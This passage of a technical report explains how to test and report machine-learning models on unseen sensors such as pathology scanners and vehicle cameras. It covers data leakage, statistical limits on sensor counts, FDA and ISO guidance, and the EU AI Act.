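The main difficulty in testing is that the right answers are often missing. A hospital may take biopsies only from patients whom a program flags, so nobody finds out about the ones it misses. The hospital can still track how many patients the program flags. If it flags 20% of 1,000 patients before a change of scanner and 12% of 1,000 afterwards, the drop is about five times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the hospital's patients may also have become healthier. Rescanning old slides on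 the new machine would show how much of the drop comes from the scanner.

Monitoring also has to record which sensor produced each reading. If accuracy is 50% on the 5% of a fleet with a new camera and stays at 90% on the rest, the fleet's average accuracy falls only to 88%.

### How data leaks into a test on unseen sensors

Information about a supposedly unseen sensor can reach a model by several routes.

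Model selection can inflate the accuracy reported for a new sensor. If ten networks are all exactly 80% accurate on a new scanner, and a team tests each on a different set of 200 images from it, the best score will average about 84% by chance. The inflation is smaller if all ten networks are tested on the same 200 images, because their errors overlap. If the networks differ in true accuracy, picking the best one also adapts the choice to that scanner.

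A cleaner procedure uses the other sensors to choose the model. With five sensors, A to E, a team that wants to test on E trains each candidate on three of the other four and scores it on the fourth, repeating this so that each of the four is left out once. It then trains the best candidate on all four and uses the data from E for the first time to test it. Doing this for every test sensor takes ten training runs per candidate, one for each pair of sensors left out, plus five final runs. Ten candidates therefore need 105 runs, which takes a lot of compute for a large network.

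When several sensors record the same object, images of that object can end up in both the training and test sets. If 100 slides are each scanned on five machines and a random 80% of the 500 images go into the training set, nearly every test image will show tissue that is also in the training set, so a network can score well by memorizing the tissue. For any one test image, the chance that the other four scans of the same slide are all in the test set is less than 1 in 600.

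If a team holds out one scanner but trains on images of the same slides from the other scanners, the same problem remains, as in SPECTRA's matching test. The team has to hold out both the scanner and the test slides, for instance by training on 80 slides from four scanners and testing on the other 20 slides from the fifth. This leaves 320 images for training and 20 for testing, and the other 160 go unused.

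Pretraining is harder to check because a foundation model trained on slides from many hospitals may have seen images from the test scanner, and its developer may not have published a list of scanners. In the draft guidance, FDA asks manufacturers who use a pretrained model to specify the dataset used to pretrain it. Without that information, a team can say only that it knows of no earlier exposure to the sensor.

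A simulator can also contain information about the test sensor that comes from test results as well as the data sheet. Designers may test a model on a real camera, see it fail in glare, add glare to the simulator and test again on the same camera. After a few rounds, the training data has been partly fitted to that camera. A team can avoid this by publishing its randomisation ranges before testing and reserving one sensor for a single final test.

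Ordinary preprocessing can also leak information. If a program subtracts the new camera's average brightness, computed over all its images, it has used unlabelled data from that camera. This may be sensible, but it makes the method a form of domain adaptation.

In draft guidance on medical software, FDA recommends keeping test data out of the development process and hidden from the model's developers to prevent "opportunistic tweaking".

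### Why the number of sensors limits the conclusion

Suppose a product would fail on a share p of all the sensors it might meet. If a team picks n of these sensors at random, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Sensors tested, all passing | 95% upper bound on the share that would fail |
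|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

A product that passes on all seven sensors tested could therefore still fail on a third of the sensors on the market. This bound is a pessimistic limit rather than a best guess. Someone who started out considering every failure rate equally likely would, after five passes, expect about one sensor in seven to fail. A single failure among seven sensors raises the bound from 35% to 52%.

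More images do not lower the bound, because they only make it clearer whether each tested sensor passes. Average scores have the same limit. Let τ be the standard deviation of true accuracy between sensors, and σ the standard deviation of results on single images. The average over n sensors with m images each has a standard error of

√( τ²/n + σ²/(nm) )

At an accuracy of about 80%, σ is 40 points. If τ is 8 points, the results are:

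| Sensors | Images per sensor | Total images | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 3.6 points |
| 5 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 3.6 points |
| 20 | 250 | 5,000 | 1.9 points |

Using a hundred times as many images from the same five sensors barely reduces the standard error, but spreading the original 5,000 images over 20 sensors nearly halves it. A team that treated all 5,000 images as independent would report a standard error of 0.6 points, about a sixth of the correct value for five sensors. The FDA warns of the same mistake in tests with several observations per patient, where ignoring the correlation between observations can make confidence intervals too narrow.

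The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the tested sensors were drawn at random. Research teams usually test the sensors they own, and they learn less from four units of one design than from four unrelated designs. The sample also can't include sensors that haven't been built yet.

On the other hand, the bound does not account for engineering knowledge. If cameras differ mainly in focal length, and a model passes with a short, a medium and a long one, it will probably pass with those in between. Three cameras may then support a stronger conclusion than the 63% in the table. But this argument depends on knowing which properties matter, and SITR's poor transfer to DIGIT suggests that this can be hard.

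### How an average hides the worst sensor

In this invented transfer matrix, a team has trained a model on each of five sensors in turn and tested it on all five.

| Trained on | Tested on A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 89 | 91 | 52 |
| B | 91 | 94 | 90 | 92 | 55 |
| C | 90 | 91 | 95 | 90 | 49 |
| D | 92 | 90 | 91 | 96 | 54 |
| E | 84 | 82 | 85 | 83 | 93 |

*Invented accuracies in per cent.*

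The average over the 20 transfers to another sensor is 82%, but models trained on A to D average only 52.5% on sensor E. Models trained and tested on E reach 93%, so its readings contain enough information for the task and the problem is the transfer. Adding five more sensors that behave like A to D would raise the average to about 86% without any improvement on E.

The rows can help a developer choose a training sensor. Transfer from B and transfer from E have similar averages, 82% and 83.5%, but the worst result is 55% from B and 82% from E. E is the better choice for a developer who doesn't know which sensor customers will use.

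A model's lowest score across sensors can understate its accuracy. If a model is exactly 80% accurate on each of seven sensors and the team tests 100 images per sensor, the lowest of the seven scores will average about 75% by chance. The lowest score also tends to fall as a team tests more sensors, so more thorough testing tends to make a model look worse. A report should therefore give every sensor's score with its confidence interval and number of images, so that readers can judge whether the lowest score reflects more than chance.

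### What a useful report contains

The following entries are for an invented program that grades tumours.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Training sensors and settings | Scanners A, B and C at 40×, with the makers' default colour settings |
| Test sensors and settings | Scanners D and E, one unit of each, same magnification, neither used to choose the model |
| Randomisation ranges | Brightness ±20%, blur of 0 to 1 pixel, fixed before testing |
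| Calibration data needed | 30 slides rescanned on each new machine, without diagnoses |
| Scores with 95% intervals | D: AUC 0.91 (0.88 to 0.94). E: AUC 0.84 (0.80 to 0.88) |
| Probability calibration | Among tumours given a probability of 80% to 90%, 84% were high grade on D and 66% on E |
| Rejected images | 2% on D, 9% on E |
| Do not use | At 20×, on unlisted scanner models, or after a change of colour settings until a new check |

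On scanner E, the program ranks patients fairly well but overstates the probability of a high-grade tumour, so a cut-off that suits scanner D would raise too many alarms on E. Reporting only the average AUC of 0.875 would omit these details, which are the most useful part of the result.

For a car, the settings include each camera's position, direction and field of view. A reader would also need these to calculate a measure such as Rig Contrastive Distance.

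Developers should state when a calibration stops being valid, as well as how to perform it. The FDA's draft asks manufacturers to describe any calibration that users must repeat, when they must repeat it and how they can tell that it has gone wrong. For example, users might need to record new reference presses for a robot's touch sensor each time they change its gel pad.

Rejected images matter because a program can improve its score by rejecting difficult ones. The FDA illustrates this with two hypothetical programs that use the same model to diagnose skin disease from phone photographs but reject different numbers of them. To add figures to this example, suppose the model would get 900 of 1,000 photographs right. A program that rejects none scores 90%. Another rejects 150, including 70 that the model would get wrong, and scores 96.5% on the rest. If all the rejected photographs count as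 errors, the second program's score drops to 82%.

The FDA recommends reporting the share of rejected cases and making this worst-case calculation. Both are especially useful for a new sensor, because a quality filter designed for one camera may reject many usable images from another.

### Medical software in the United States

A company that wants to sell AI software as a medical device in the United States usually needs FDA authorisation. Under the common 510(k) route, it has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk.

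FDA's 2025 draft guidance describes what companies should send with such applications. The draft is not binding, and even in final guidance FDA uses "should" for recommendations. FDA still listed the document as a draft in July 2026, and its guidance agenda places the final version on the B-list, the lower of two priority levels.

FDA's draft covers much of what a report on new sensors needs. FDA asks companies to list compatible input devices, or the specifications such devices must meet, and acceptable acquisition protocols. Companies should give confidence intervals for all performance estimates and break results down by equipment, such as camera brand. They should also test robustness to foreseeable changes in the input where the risk justifies it.

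FDA's recommendations on the number of test sites and patients are weaker. It says that at least three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate, but three hospitals can use the same scanner model. It asks for a sample large enough to support a firm conclusion about a camera brand only if the company makes a specific claim about that brand. Otherwise, it asks for reasonable numbers of patients. If a program is right for 14 of 15 patients with one brand, its measured accuracy is 93%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to nearly 100%.

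The FDA also describes precision studies, which repeat a measurement on the same patient. They test repeatability with the same operator and device, and reproducibility with different ones. Reproducibility tests can use paired capture, in which several scanners record the same patient. But a precision study does not compare results with the true diagnosis, so a program that made the same mistake on every scanner would do very well.

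Once a product is on sale, US rules require its manufacturer to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Active monitoring of accuracy is mostly just recommended. The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) device, although it can require one for some device types or as a condition of approval for higher-risk products. A gradual loss of accuracy on one scanner might therefore go unreported if nobody connects it with an injury or recognises it as a malfunction.

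### Adding a scanner under an agreed plan

A company might need a new application each time it adds a scanner that could significantly affect its program's safety or effectiveness. American law lets the company avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, in which FDA agrees to specific future changes when it authorises the product. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the final guidance on such plans for AI software.

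An earlier edition of that FDA guidance lists "different makes, models, or versions" of an imaging system among the changes that may be suitable to include in a plan. The plan must describe each change, set out the tests and pass marks, and assess the risks.

FDA gives the hypothetical example of a program that analyses skin lesions and was tested with one camera. The maker's plan for later changes allows other phones and tablets whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The maker tests two new phones, finds performance statistically equivalent to the original, and updates the label without needing a new application. Adding a thermal camera would require a new application, because the plan does not mention that technology.

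Showing statistical equivalence is stricter than finding no significant difference. Suppose accuracy on a new phone is 3 points lower, with a confidence interval from 8 points lower to 2 points higher. The difference is not significant, but accuracy could be 8 points lower. If the test plan allows a difference of at most 5 points, the whole interval has to lie within 5 points of zero, so this phone would fail.

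The guidance is advisory, but an authorised plan has legal force. FDA says departing from the plan would generally make a product "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or a court injunction.

ArteraAI Prostate, which estimates the risk that prostate cancer will spread or cause death within ten years, has such a plan. FDA's decision summary and authorisation order limit the program to FDA-cleared scanners that are either already authorised for use with it or have passed the tests in the plan. The stated purposes in FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for ArteraAI Breast include a similar plan for more scanners and file formats. FDA cleared that product, with its plan, on 4 May 2026 (FDA, 2026).

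Artera, the manufacturer, says the plan for its prostate program lets it add scanners without further 510(k) applications. This matches FDA's documents, but it describes only the regulatory procedure, not the program's accuracy on any added scanner.

Users of Paige Prostate, which marks suspicious areas in prostate biopsies, must produce their images with "the designated digital pathology scanner", according to FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN200080)*. Innolitics' *Paige Prostate*, a third-party summary, identifies this as the Philips Ultra Fast Scanner and reports that the algorithm alone had a sensitivity of 94.5% and a specificity of 94.0%. These figures don't measure its accuracy on other scanners, such as those from Leica or Hamamatsu.

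Paige Prostate's authorisation excludes scanners it does not name, and Artera's plan requires tests before a hospital can use a new one, so neither approach depends on a model working on an unseen scanner. Both are cautious ways to handle sensor shift, but a test on one unit of a scanner model cannot rule out differences between units or later changes in settings.

### Standards for vehicles

For vehicles, the main documents come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

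ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise because a system is not good enough for its situation, even though nothing has broken, such as when a detector misses a pedestrian against a low sun. Developers look for conditions that trigger such failures and try to reduce the risk from known and unknown scenarios. A model that misjudges distances through a new lens fits the standard's description, since both the lens and the software may be working as designed.

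ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including how datasets are collected and maintained. Both documents describe a process for making and supporting a safety case, but leave developers to decide how many cameras or lidars a particular model must pass tests on.

Simulated tests also need a description of the simulated sensor. ISO (2025) has drafted a standard for this, ISO/DIS 11010-2, which classifies simulation models of radar, lidar, camera and ultrasonic sensors. It separates the physical part of a sensor from the part that processes its data. For cameras, it defines two places where a simulator can supply images, either before the lens model or directly at the model of the imaging chip. In the second case, the sensor model adds no lens distortion, so a test of new lenses includes distortion only if the images already contain it.

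The draft defines fidelity as how accurately a model replicates the physical sensor, and says that the fidelity needed depends on the use. But the model classes in this edition are not based on specific sensor effects, so two camera models could presumably fall into the same class even if only one includes motion blur. A class number would help engineers exchange models, but a test report would still need to list the simulated effects and compare them with a real device.

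Standards do not show how carmakers choose sensors in practice. Gamage and Donzella list three common approaches: engineering experience, suppliers' specifications and statistics on the sensors in existing automated vehicles. Carmakers then use simulations to check things such as coverage and legal constraints. Gamage and Donzella argue that these methods rarely measure how the choice of sensors affects the perception software.

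Developers' own accounts, such as NVIDIA's description of its re-rendering workflow, are no substitute for scores from the real vehicle, camera by camera.

### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. Possible measures under the Act include backup and fail-safe plans. Providers must state accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use.

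Article 13 adds that the instructions must describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect the expected accuracy or robustness. So a provider that knows its program does badly on one make of scanner would seem to have to disclose this. Neither article requires a test on unseen sensors or sets a minimum score. Much will therefore depend on technical standards and on how regulators interpret words such as "appropriate".

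These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives a new start date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists directly, such as some systems that identify people from camera images. For AI in products that certain other EU safety laws already cover, the new date is 2 August 2028.

Article 15 does not apply directly to cars that need approval under EU vehicle law. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed vehicle rules on AI safety components. Carmakers' binding duties on robustness will therefore come from those rules.
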